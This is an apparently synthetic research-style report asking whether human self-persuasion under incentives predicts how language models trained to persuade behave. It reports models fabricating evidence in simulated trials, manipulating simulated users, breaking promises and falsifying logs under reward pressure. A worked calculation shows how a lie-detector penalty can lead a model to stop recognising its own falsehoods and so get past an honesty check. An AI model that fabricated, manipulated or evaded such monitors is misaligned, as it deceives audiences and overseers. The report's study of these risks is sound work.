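# What human persuasion incentives can and cannot tell us about language models trained to persuade

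## The inference from paid human persuaders to trained models

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and developers can train one to be persuasive. In the simplest set-up, the model argues for a position, the developers measure how far the audience's opinion moved towards it, and training then makes the arguments that moved opinion furthest more likely. This score, called an attitude-change reward, is much like a sales commission. A salesperson on commission earns money when the customer is persuaded to buy, and earns just as much if part of what persuaded the customer was false.

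Researchers already train models this way. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had one model play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and another play the juror. The juror was a simulated audience, meaning a language model that plays the listener and supplies the reward. After three rounds, the prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest and listed wrongful convictions as a loss for the prosecution, but the reward included neither condition. It was an outcome-only reward, which scores the result and not how the model reached it. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a related setup in which a small model learns to persuade across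 1,800 scenarios while two larger models with frozen weights play the listener and the judge, though part of the reward scores the process as well as the outcome.

It is natural to look to people for a forecast of what such training does to honesty. People with a stake in persuading tend to shade the truth, and they often come to believe their own case, as Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, found even among experienced debaters whom competitions had assigned a side at random. So the inference runs:

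- People whose pay or assignment depends on persuading become less careful about truth, and their own beliefs drift towards their case.
- An attitude-change reward is to a model what pay is to a person.
- A model trained on such a reward should therefore become less careful about truth, and its beliefs should drift too.

The middle line is the problem because it could mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

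### Three grounds for the inference

On the most modest reading, paid human persuaders and trained models share only an incentive. A persuader's commission and a model's reward for attitude change both rise as the audience is persuaded, whether or not the claims are true. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) formalizes this incentive using Bayesian persuasion, a part of game theory in which a Sender decides what information to reveal to a rational Receiver. In general, the Sender's payoff, v(a, ω), can depend on both the Receiver's action, a, and the true state of the world, ω. In Cheng and You's version, the payoff doesn't depend on ω, and the Sender scores more when the Receiver's stance is nearer the target. They then train a small model, using as its reward this score minus the score that the Receiver's prior opinion would have produced.

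The incentive that paid persuaders and trained models share supports a prediction about the models' outputs, but not about what they believe. Training will favour whatever moves the audience, so if false claims move it further than true ones, false claims should become more common, as they did in the Old Bailey experiment. But the incentive doesn't guarantee dishonesty. As Cheng and You stress, a Sender can gain by choosing which true things to disclose. In their theory, the Sender publicly commits in advance to a rule linking signals to facts, and the Receiver allows for that rule. A language model writing free text has made no such commitment, so honest persuasion is likely to be less tidy in practice than the theory suggests.

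Another reading starts from the text that models learn from, which includes courtroom speeches, advertising copy and many stories about swindlers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters from such text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. On their account, training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that input. If the high-scoring replies are the kind an unscrupulous salesman would give, the model may also pick up traits of the salesman that the reward didn't require. This report calls this ground for the inference the inherited pattern.

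The idea that models learn characters from human text makes broader but less certain predictions than the shared incentive does. Traits that go together in human writing should go together in the model, even in settings where no reward ever favoured them. Framing should matter too. Marks and colleagues compare praising a child for bullying with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child may do nearly the same things in both cases, but the praise teaches a different lesson about character. They say they don't know how completely such characters explain what a model does. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training strengthens inside a model, also forecasts that imitating human text will matter less as developers optimise behaviour harder.

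The strongest version of the inference is that the psychological mechanism that leads paid persuaders to slant their claims and change their own beliefs also operates in the model. If so, the human findings would carry over in some detail, including the conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect. This version is also by far the hardest to establish, because quite different processes can produce similar outputs.

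Suppose a researcher takes the trained prosecutor out of its role and asks whether something it said in court was true. The shared incentive gives no basis for predicting the answer, because the reward never scored answers to that question. If the model inherited a pattern from human writing, it might stand by the claim like a committed advocate in a novel, or drop it like an actor after the performance, depending on which character training selected. If it shares a mechanism with human persuaders, its own estimate should have shifted towards the prosecution's case. But a model could also sound like a sincere convert merely because human advocates write that way, so a statement of conviction is weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

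### How training changes a model

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents, so at this stage it can only continue a document. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a large pretrained model writes George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a calendar entry for 2009. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops.

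That further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen example texts. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the scores come from a second model that has learned which answers human raters prefer, the method is called RL from human feedback (RLHF). All these stages use gradient training. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Gradient training calculates which direction of change in each weight would raise the reward or lower the prediction error, moves the weights a small step that way, and repeats.

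The comparison with pay weakens here, because a salesperson knows about the commission, wants it and plans around it, while a model in ordinary RL never receives its reward. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* points out that the training program uses the reward to alter the weights after the model has finished acting. RL is often explained with a dog that learns to sit because it gets a biscuit, but the essay compares it to breeding. If you ask a hundred dogs to sit, breed from the ones that do and kill the rest, you eventually have a dog that sits, though no dog ever got a biscuit. *Reward is not the optimization target* similarly argues that reward "chisels" habits of computation into a system, which need not come to value reward. Both arguments fit the result of an experiment with the video game CoinRun, where an agent trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level kept running right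 after the experimenters had moved the coin. In training, running right had earned the same reward as seeking the coin.

This is correct about the mechanics, but it doesn't settle what a heavily trained model ends up doing, and newer evidence suggests that the pay analogy can become partly true. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other set reversed the two. They then tested each copy on a task that was impossible without a certain tool, which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use. The choice of documents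 made little difference to the early checkpoint, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what the copy had learned about the grader. So RL can produce a model that acts on its information about what gets rewarded, which at least resembles working for pay. These tests covered broken promises and falsified logs, though, so they don't show whether persuasion training has the same effect.

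### A toy calculation

The smallest possible case shows what the reward does and where belief would have to enter. Suppose a model can argue in two ways. With probability p it fabricates, that is, it makes a factual claim with no basis in the evidence it has, and otherwise it argues honestly. A fabrication moves the audience by 0.5 on average and an honest argument by 0.3. A single adjustable number z, called a logit, sets the probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected reward is then

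J = 0.5p + 0.3(1 − p).

Because p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), the gradient of the expected reward is

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(0.5 − 0.3).

At p = 0.10 this comes to 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.018. A step of size 10 adds 0.18 to z, raising z from about −2.197 to −2.017 and p from 0.10 to about 0.117. The steps get larger as p rises, and p passes one half on the eighth step.

Honest replies also get some reinforcement. At p = 0.10, each sampled fabrication pushes z up in proportion to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and each sampled honest reply pushes it down in proportion to 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Honest replies are nine times as common, but the expected change in z is still positive, at 0.1 × 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.018, as before. This is the two-action, one-logit case of an update analysed by Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023). *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* proves that, with a small enough constant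 step, the process settles with probability one on the action with the highest average reward, which in the toy case means fabricating every time.

The starting value matters a great deal in practice because training stops after a limited number of steps. From p = 0.01, the same step of size 10 raises p only to about 0.0102, and if a model never fabricates, training has no fabrication to reinforce. *The behavioral selection model* essay argues more generally that many current models probably finish RL without certain reward-earning tricks because they never tried them. The gap of 0.2 comes from the incentive, and the initial 0.10 comes from the model's earlier training, which includes human text. Both the shared incentive and the inherited pattern therefore affect the result, even in this small example.

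The update has no term for the speaker's belief, whereas a human persuader's belief often affects what a lie is worth to them. Someone who knows that a claim is false may lose some amount c by making it, through guilt, the effort of keeping a story straight or the risk to their reputation. The lie is then worth 0.5 − c, and if c is more than 0.2, honesty is worth more. A colleague who sincerely believes the same claim feels no guilt and may keep the full 0.5. The model's update is identical in the two cases. Developers can subtract a penalty when a checking program catches a fabrication, as Wei and colleagues did in some of their runs, but the penalty depends on what the program flags, regardless of what the speaker believes.

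The toy model leaves out an important complication because it has only one number controlling one choice. In a real model, the weights that select a claim overlap with the weights that compute whether the evidence supports it, so an update that makes fabrication more likely can also change what the model recognises as true. Wei and colleagues found that their models became worse at recognising fabrications as training went on. Training can therefore shift a model's beliefs even when the reward does not depend on them. Whether this counts as self-persuasion depends partly on the definition. If the term means only a shift in the persuader's own beliefs towards the position it has to argue, a side effect of training can qualify. Self-deception also requires the persuader to hold the convenient belief against the evidence and because of a motive, which the toy model does not include.

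### Deception, honest error and indifference to truth

Calling a claim fabricated does not establish what the speaker believed or intended. In 1804 the Old Bailey tried Francis Smith for the murder of Thomas Millwood, after weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith. One of the fabricated claims in Wei and colleagues' paper is that no one reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. If the model represented this claim as false and asserted it to mislead the juror, that was deception. If it represented the claim as part of the record, it made an honest error, which the AI literature usually calls a hallucination. It may also have made the claim with little regard for whether it represented the claim as true or false.

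*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure the difference. For each of many statements, it estimates the model's belief as a probability, b, and records whether the model asserts the statement (y = 1) or denies it (y = 0). The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between b and y. An r near +1 means that the model asserts what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. An r near −1 means that it lies systematically. When r is near zero, the model's claims and beliefs are nearly uncorrelated, and the index approaches 1. In the paper's experiments with shopping assistants, RLHF reduced the models' commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused them about what was true.

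The index is an imperfect measure of persuaders. For example, a model's beliefs in four statements might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is about 0.99. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, r is zero and the index is 1, the maximum, which indicates indifference to the truth. But a calculating liar would give the same answers if the first and last statements helped its case and the middle two hurt it. The correlation is also undefined if a persuader asserts every statement put to it, because y never varies.

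All of this depends on what "belief" means. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) leaves open whether language models have beliefs and refers only to the beliefs that their outputs express. Liang and colleagues infer b from the probability that a model assigns to the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer to a multiple-choice question. These are proxies for belief, and a model may answer differently when a conversation partner has already taken a side. People's reports of their own beliefs have similar faults, so comparisons between people and models rely on imperfect measures of both.

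Claims about a trained model's character need to distinguish a disposition, which is a stable tendency that shows up across situations, from a performance that ends with the prompt. The Old Bailey prompt cast the model as a prosecutor with the goal of getting a conviction, so some of what it wrote may have been a performance. Prompts can bring out a performance without changing the model's weights, and so can best-of-k selection, where the system generates k replies and sends the one that a scoring model rates highest. Gradient training changes the weights and can create a disposition, but a high reward isn't enough to tell which one. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards, depending on what motivated it. One prosecutor model may have learned to say whatever helps when the prompt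 sets up a trial, another to say whatever its grader seems to favour, and a third to say whatever persuades in any situation. Their courtroom records could be identical. If asked about the side effects of a medicine, the first might answer honestly and the third might play them down, while the second's answer would depend on who seemed to be grading it.

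## Why people come to believe what they argue, and whether training supplies the same causes

Psychologists disagree about why people who argue a case come to believe it. Each of the main explanations depends on something about the persuader, such as having a face that others can read, feeling uneasy about saying one thing and thinking another, or having looked for evidence on only one side. If that isn't true of a language model, the human finding is no reason to expect the model to come to believe what it argues, though it might do so for another reason.

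### Believing a falsehood in order to tell it well

The best-known explanation comes from evolutionary biology. In a 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, Robert Trivers suggested that if deceit is basic to animal communication, natural selection should favour animals that detect it, and should in turn favour deceivers who hide the truth from themselves. People who don't know they are saying something false can't give it away by looking nervous. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) developed the idea and added two more benefits. Sincere belief removes the mental effort of lying, and it can reduce retaliation if the falsehood is discovered, since people tend to punish a mistake less than a lie.

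Hiding the signs of lying helps only if the audience would notice them. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, review evidence that untrained people are generally poor at catching liars, although pupil dilation and fake smiles reliably indicate lying. In their own experiment, contestants who felt more confident convinced interviewers more often, even after the researchers controlled for how much confidence the contestants claimed. The researchers conclude that non-verbal cues partly explained this.

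Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argues that self-deception may have evolved because it benefits the self-deceiver directly, rather than by helping to fool others. A common suggestion is that optimism gets people to attempt things worth attempting. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, objects that a mind could get the same result without the false belief. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth the risk. Someone who acts only on chances above 50% would have to overestimate the odds to try it, but with a threshold of 30% they could see the odds accurately and still try it. For Pinker, self-deception makes evolutionary sense only when there is someone else to deceive.

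### Discomfort, inference and one-sided search

Dissonance theory explains changes in belief without reference to an audience. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when they have acted against their own views, and since they can't undo the act, they ease the discomfort by changing the view. In the classic experiments, beginning with Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith's in 1959, researchers induced people to do or say something that contradicted their views, then found that their private attitudes had shifted toward what they had done or said. The explanation requires that people already have an attitude, feel responsible for the act, and feel discomfort that they want to relieve.

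The timing of the change helps distinguish this account from Trivers's. In a dissonance experiment, people's beliefs change in response to something they have already done. Schwardmann and van der Weele point out that their contestants became more confident in anticipation of having to persuade someone, before they had tried to.

Self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s, also explains attitude change without relying on discomfort. Bem argued that people are often unsure what they think and work it out partly by watching what they do, as an onlooker would. Someone who has just spent an hour defending a tax may conclude that they support it. This explanation works best when the original attitude is weak, and it requires the person to overlook an obvious alternative explanation for their behaviour, such as having been told which side to take.

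A persuader's beliefs can also drift because people preparing a case look mainly for points in its favour, and may then mistake what they found for a fair sample. Suppose a debater starts undecided and finds four favourable facts, each of which would be 1.5 times as likely to turn up in a random sample if the motion were right. A debater who treats these as a random sample will multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, and go from 50% confidence to about 84%. But if a determined search would have turned up four such facts whether or not the motion was right, they are not evidence for it, and the debater should still be at 50%.

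Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes an experiment by Trivers, von Hippel and colleagues that shows how a search can become one-sided. People paid to write a flattering speech about a stranger stopped watching videos of him sooner when the early ones showed him behaving well. The payment may explain why they stopped, but after that they could form a favorable opinion without any further motive, just by forgetting that they had missed the later videos.

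### Whether biased belief is self-deception

In *Self-deception*, a reply to von Hippel and Trivers, Mercier (2011) accepts that people have the biases the two describe but denies that those biases exist to deceive the self. Mercier sees them as by-products of a tendency to think well of ourselves, a tendency to reason in ways that confirm what we already believe, and our lack of access to our own unconscious minds. Mercier also thinks von Hippel and Trivers underrate the risk that people with systematically wrong beliefs become worse at getting their messages across. In Scientific American, Mercier calls the concept of self-deception misleading because no part of a person is deliberately fooling another part.

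That objection has most force against the traditional philosophical model, which treats self-deception as ordinary deception with one person in both roles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains, this model leads to two paradoxes: self-deceivers would have to believe both a claim and its opposite, and they would have to be fooled by a trick they knew they were playing. Philosophers who still hold that self-deception is intentional usually separate the deceiver from the deceived, either as parts of one mind or as the same person at different times. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an official destroys the records of an illegal activity and plants false ones, expecting to forget having done so. A year later, the official consults the false records and sincerely concludes that the activity never happened.

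Other philosophers argue that self-deception doesn't require an intention to deceive oneself. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, attributes the puzzles to the assumption that deceiving oneself must resemble deceiving someone else. On Mele's account, roughly, people deceive themselves if a motive biases how they treat the evidence and so leads them to a false belief, when the evidence they have favours the opposite conclusion. The encyclopedia's example is a mother who badly wants her daughter not to have learning difficulties and misreads the signs of them. She doesn't have to intend to misread them, or know the truth at any level. Mele later added that the person must consciously accept a significant chance of being wrong, and must wrongly believe they reasoned properly.

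Pinker defines self-deception more strictly. It requires two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one not, and the part of the mind that holds the accurate one must control what information reaches the other part. By this definition, a thermostat that reads low isn't deceiving itself, and neither is a person who is merely biased.

Whether a trained model counts as deceiving itself depends on which of these definitions applies. If self-deception must be intentional, researchers would need evidence that the model had something like a plan to mislead itself. Pinker's condition requires an accurate representation that is still present in the network and restricts what the rest of it can use, and researchers could at least look for that. Mele's account requires neither, but it does require a motive, and it is hard to say what would count as one in a model that never receives its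 reward. Self-persuasion is easier to establish because researchers don't have to decide whether the model had a motive.

### What gradient training supplies

Training could produce a shift of this kind in two ways. A model that believed its own case might earn a higher reward than one that didn't. Or belief might shift as a side effect of changes that raise reward for some other reason. Von Hippel and Trivers's theory corresponds to the first way, and one-sided search to the second.

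The mental effort of lying gives a model little reason to believe what it argues. People find it hard to keep two stories straight because their attention and memory are limited, but a model can usually access the whole conversation as it writes, and it doesn't get tired. It has also learned to represent both what is true and what a character says is true, because it couldn't predict stories about liars very well otherwise. A reward based only on outcomes doesn't penalize the effort of tracking both. A small model under heavy training might run short of capacity and free some by losing track of the truth, but this is conjecture.

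Sincerity can soften a speaker's punishment only if the same speaker later has to answer for what it said and its accusers care whether it meant to mislead. Neither condition held in the Old Bailey experiment. No one asked the prosecutor after a trial why it had invented a witness, and even in the runs with a penalty, sincerity did not reduce it.

Dissonance also depends on a self that feels responsible for its acts, and nothing in a gradient update corresponds to discomfort. Self-perception carries over more easily because it requires only a record of past behavior and an inference from it. Within a conversation, a model has such a record because it reads its own earlier arguments as it writes the next one, and it may stay consistent with them.

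That effect would normally end with the conversation, but training could produce a more lasting version in the model's weights. RL makes a model's successful claims more probable, and training on text can change what a model treats as true, as Højmark and colleagues' invented documents did for o3. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models to please simulated users. The models' private reasoning then consistently justified whatever behaviour had earned high rewards, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers speculate that the models may have absorbed the justifications they had been giving to users, but warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

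Pinker argues that when several decisions draw on the same information, it is generally best to keep the information accurate and change the decision rule. Suppose you dress too warmly because you put on a sweater whenever the thermometer reads 65°F. You could fix this by making the thermometer read 5 degrees too high, but then it would read 35°F on a 30°F night, and you would leave your potted plants out to freeze. It is better to put on the sweater at a lower temperature.

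A person's beliefs usually affect decisions beyond what to argue. A salesperson who sincerely overrates a car, for example, may buy one. When developers train a model only to persuade, the only decision that affects its reward is what to tell the audience. If its sense of what the evidence supports becomes less accurate, no other task in that training will suffer and so help correct it. This leaves the model's beliefs unprotected, though it doesn't push them towards the model's case. That would fit the decline in recognition that Wei and colleagues found under a reward with no penalty for known falsehoods. Mixing in tasks that require accurate answers, as general-purpose training does, should provide some protection.

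Pinker also remarks that if only one decision uses a piece of information, a system could go straight from stimulus to response without representing that information separately. A model might likewise learn which sentences persuade jurors without consulting any estimate of whether those sentences are true. It would then be indifferent to truth without having changed its beliefs.

Of the human causes, one-sided search is the one that training comes closest to reproducing. The Old Bailey prosecutor's training data was one-sided, although the model didn't search for facts itself because its prompt contained a fixed list of evidence. Every speech it learned from argued for conviction, and training most strongly reinforced the speeches that moved the juror furthest. Nothing in the update corrects for the model never having been asked to argue for the defence. A human debater who failed to make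 that correction would end up overconfident. But making a sentence more probable in a courtroom speech is different from concluding that it is true, and whether the first leads to the second has to be tested.

The effect should also depend on how developers assign the sides. If a company trains a model on thousands of conversations that all favour its own product, a belief that the product is good could build up in the weights. If the model instead argues for a randomly chosen side each time, the effects on its beliefs about any one topic should roughly cancel out. It could still learn a general habit of finding its assigned side more plausible, but it would have to form that belief anew in each conversation.

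### A speaker with no face or voice

In von Hippel and Trivers's theory, the main benefit of self-deception is that it hides physical signs of lying, such as dilated pupils or a cracking voice. A model that communicates only in text has no such signs to hide. The simulated juror reads only the prosecutor's words, so if a model that disbelieves a claim can write the same words as one that believes it, both earn the same reward and training does not favour the believer. Commenting on von Hippel and Trivers, Harnad (2011) asked why unconscious robots would bother to misinform themselves in order to misinform others. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* reports an experiment that supports this doubt. Language models trained by evaluators with a systematic bias learned to produce falsehoods that exploited the bias, but they did not appear to believe them.

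The argument assumes that belief leaves no trace in writing, which is doubtful even for people. The paid persuaders who watched videos of a stranger made their case in writing, so their readers could not see their faces. According to Scientific American, those whose own opinion had moved towards their assigned side still wrote the more convincing speeches. Sincerity can apparently help a writer as well as a speaker, perhaps because sincere writers choose better examples or hedge less.

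Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, 300 questions about moral dilemmas and contested opinions, and treated each model's most common answer over five attempts as its belief. They discarded questions on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145. The models then debated these questions in writing before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose the winner. All four models were rated as more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured beforehand. This was also true when a model argued to the judge without an opponent.

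The judge's own opinions could have produced this result, which otherwise seems to refute the claim that a text model gains nothing from sincerity. In each format, the judge picked the same side of a question 78% to 86% of the time on average, no matter who was arguing. Models from different companies learn from similar text and probably agree on many moral questions, so a debater defending its own view would often have been defending the judge's view too. When Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that the same debater had written for the two sides, it rated the arguments against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant, which counts against the idea that models write better when sincere. The researchers also describe their measure of belief as relatively weak.

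Even if models argue better for claims they believe, training them to persuade wouldn't necessarily change their beliefs. A model could get better at arguing for claims it disbelieves by coming to believe them, or by learning to write equally well without believing them. The second seems more direct, because the reward acts on the text, and a model that has to argue either side of a question can't gain much from a fixed belief in one of them. Pinker's reasoning also supports the second, since the model would change its decision rule but not its information.

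### When failing to recognise a falsehood pays

The case against self-persuasion changes if someone can see what the model believes. *Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues (2021), distinguishes a truthful system, whose statements match the world, from an honest one, whose statements match its own beliefs. Developers may find honesty easier to enforce, because checking it requires a way to measure the model's beliefs but doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. But a model can make its statements and beliefs match by changing either one. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies Trivers's theory to AI on this basis. An agent that believed its own false statements would pass an honesty check, but people would still be deceived.

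The toy calculation from the previous section can be extended to show how this might happen. Keep p, the probability of fabricating, and the average gains of 0.5 for a fabrication and 0.3 for an honest argument. Let q be the probability that the model recognises a fabrication as false when it makes one, and suppose a lie detector takes 0.4 off the reward whenever it does. The expected reward is now

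J = p(0.5 − 0.4q) + 0.3(1 − p).

At q = 0.9, a fabrication gets an average reward of 0.14, which is less than honesty gets. Once q falls below one half, fabrication again gets the higher reward. J changes with q at a rate of −0.4p, so lowering q always raises the reward for a model that sometimes fabricates.

What training does first depends on where the model starts. Suppose q has its own adjustable logit, just as p does. The gradients for the two logits are

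for fabrication: p(1 − p)(0.2 − 0.4q)

for recognition: −0.4p × q(1 − q).

For a model that rarely fabricates, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, these come to −0.0144 and −0.0036, so the first step of training pushes four times as hard against fabricating as against recognising fabrications. For a model that already fabricates most of the time, with p = 0.9 and the same q, they are −0.0144 and −0.0324, so the push against recognition is more than twice as strong as the push against fabrication. In this simple case, a developer who adds a lie detector after a model has learned to fabricate risks reducing the model's ability to notice its own falsehoods faster than its tendency to produce them.

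Whatever the model believes, penalizing it for any claim that the evidence doesn't support removes this incentive. Every fabrication is then worth 0.1, and q has no effect on the reward. But this requires someone to know which claims the evidence supports.

Unlike the toy model, a real model may use the same knowledge for other tasks, and it would lose reward on those tasks if it became worse at recognising falsehoods, which works against the drift. It might also keep recognising its falsehoods and change only the internal signals that the detector reads, concealing its beliefs without changing them. Still, the calculation suggests, in answer to Harnad's question, that robots would have a reason to misinform themselves if their trainers could inspect their beliefs and penalised any mismatch with what they said.

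### The human pattern in the training text

Even if this reasoning about incentives is correct, a trained model might still behave like a self-persuaded human because it learned from human writing. That writing is full of people who talk themselves into things, such as advocates who grow certain of a client's innocence and salespeople who come to believe their own pitch. A model that predicts such text well may learn that a character who argues for something usually goes on to believe it. If Marks and colleagues are right about where the Assistant comes from, it could have this habit without any of the human causes, such as a guilty conscience or a face that gives away lies.

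An inherited habit should appear even in models that nobody has trained to persuade, and it should depend on details that matter to human characters, such as whether the speaker chose to make the argument or had to. Researchers have run a dissonance experiment of this kind on GPT-4o. A habit that exists only because training rewarded it should be absent before that training and should grow with the reward.

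Human text offers other characters to imitate, though, including many who argue for a living without believing what they say. When Carro and colleagues let models choose which side to defend, and described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own view, the models often switched to the side the judge would prefer. They rarely switched without that description, so the switching looks more like an attempt to win over the judge than a change of belief.

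Inherited habits and rewards may also work together. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that rewarding a small model for one kind of choice shifted its written reasoning towards that choice, and that rewarding the opposite choice shifted it the other way. The reward evidently set the direction, but it didn't have to teach the model how to rationalise, because the model's training text already contained many examples of people making excuses.

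## Experiments on people paid or assigned to persuade

People usually choose what to argue for, which makes it hard to tell whether arguing changed their minds. A lawyer who believes in a client's innocence may have taken the case for that reason. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the task or the side at random, then asking the persuaders in private what they believe, often paying for accurate answers. They have repeatedly found that people's beliefs move towards the case they have to make. But the shifts in the best-controlled experiments are modest, and researchers disagree about whether the persuaders are deceiving themselves.

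### Paying people to persuade

*Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) reports that people paid to make a stranger look good stopped watching videos of the stranger once they had seen enough good behaviour. Scientific American describes a matching pattern among people paid to make the stranger look bad. The paper's conclusion that being convinced made people more persuasive is less secure, because the researchers decided who was paid for what but only measured how convinced each person became. A trait that makes people both easy to convince and good at writing might explain part of the result.

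Schwardmann and van der Weele dealt with that problem by using luck to change people's confidence. In their main experiment, 288 people in Munich took a short intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, who played employers, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. The future persuaders put it at 62.0% on average, and the others, who knew nothing about the interviews, put it at 57.8%. The true average had to be 50%. The gap between the two groups is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level if one person in the comparison group, who answered 5%, is excluded. The gap was larger in a follow-up with 400 people, at 60.8% against 54.4%.

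To test whether confidence persuades, the researchers gave each persuader a hint about whether they were in the top two. A computer drew a ball that had a 75% chance of being black if the person was in the top two and a 25% chance if not. Two people with the same standing could therefore differ in confidence by chance. In the interview, each persuader said in a single sentence how likely they were to be in the top two. Among people with the same actual standing, employers gave estimates nearly 6 points higher to those whose ball was black. Each extra point of private confidence raised the employers' estimate by about 0.3 points, although the data are compatible with anything from under 0.1 to almost 0.6. The interviews were face to face, so the result may not extend to persuaders who only write.

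In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) studied written persuasion. They gave 600 Americans an online general-knowledge test with 30 questions. Half the participants wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, then estimated their own score for money. The other half made the estimate before they knew about the essay. Actual scores were almost identical in the two groups, but the group that wrote first gave estimates that were 0.82 of a question higher relative to actual scores. They also thought they had beaten 73% of the other participants, compared with 70% in the group that estimated first.

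Some online participants could pick ten of their answers to check before starting their task. Among those about to write the essay, 80% of the answers they picked were correct, against 67% among those about to estimate their score. The gap arose mainly because the second group, who were paid for accuracy, chose questions they had probably got wrong. When Soldà and colleagues repeated this part with 100 students in a laboratory, the essay writers did tilt their sample in their own favour, by about 12 percentage points. The researchers had also predicted that people would inflate their beliefs more when they could choose their own feedback, but found no clear evidence of that online.

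Pay doesn't always make people more convincing. PsyPost reported on research in which people donated less after hearing from charity persuaders who had received an incentive, even though the donors didn't know that an incentive might be involved. In a second study, viewers rated the video appeals of incentivised students as less sincere. The researchers suspect that a personal reward clashes with asking others to be generous. If the students did persuade themselves, it evidently didn't make them seem more sincere.

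### Debaters on random sides

Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. These debaters had experience of persuading and reason to care about it, while laboratory participants may have little of either. The organisers assigned sides at random for each of 19 motions. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without research, and then argued for about an hour. They knew the assignment was random, so it gave them no reason to think their side was right.

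The researchers measured three things. First, they asked debaters how likely it was that certain factual claims related to the motion were true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, one claim was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, which would have helped the side supporting the motion. Second, they asked how likely supporters of the motion were to win most of the debates going on in other rooms, which depends on the strength of the case and not on the debater's own skill. Third, debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one with a stake in the issue.

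At the start of the tournament, the future supporters and opponents of each motion had the same factual beliefs on average. The gaps that opened up between them were as follows:

| Measure | Just before the debate | Just after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the motion | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that its supporters would win elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online only) |
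| Donation, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 of a step, not statistically significant | 0.20 of a step |

The first two gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation before the debate, a small difference between individuals. If answers on each side follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen supporter of the motion will give a more favourable answer than a randomly chosen opponent about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if sides had no effect.

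Averaged over the three measures, the field effect is only 21% of the average in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. This comparison probably makes the field effect look weaker than it is. Much of the laboratory average comes from mock trials, wage negotiations and games about financial advice, where the effects were roughly 0.8 to 1.5 standard deviations. In the newer experiments they reviewed, in which people rated their own test performance, the effects were 0.31 and 0.11, close to the 0.26 for debaters' factual beliefs. Some of the older figures may also be too high. When Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated one of the mock trials in 2019, the effects were about half the original size.

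Hearing the other side for an hour did little to bring opposing debaters' views closer together. They had been listening, since at the online tournaments they could list an average of 3.5 arguments for their opponents' side after the debate, up from 2.8 before. Factual disagreement between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters did shrink, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the assigned sides stayed apart because the debate kept reinforcing them, while the political gap narrowed because many debaters had to argue against their own politics.

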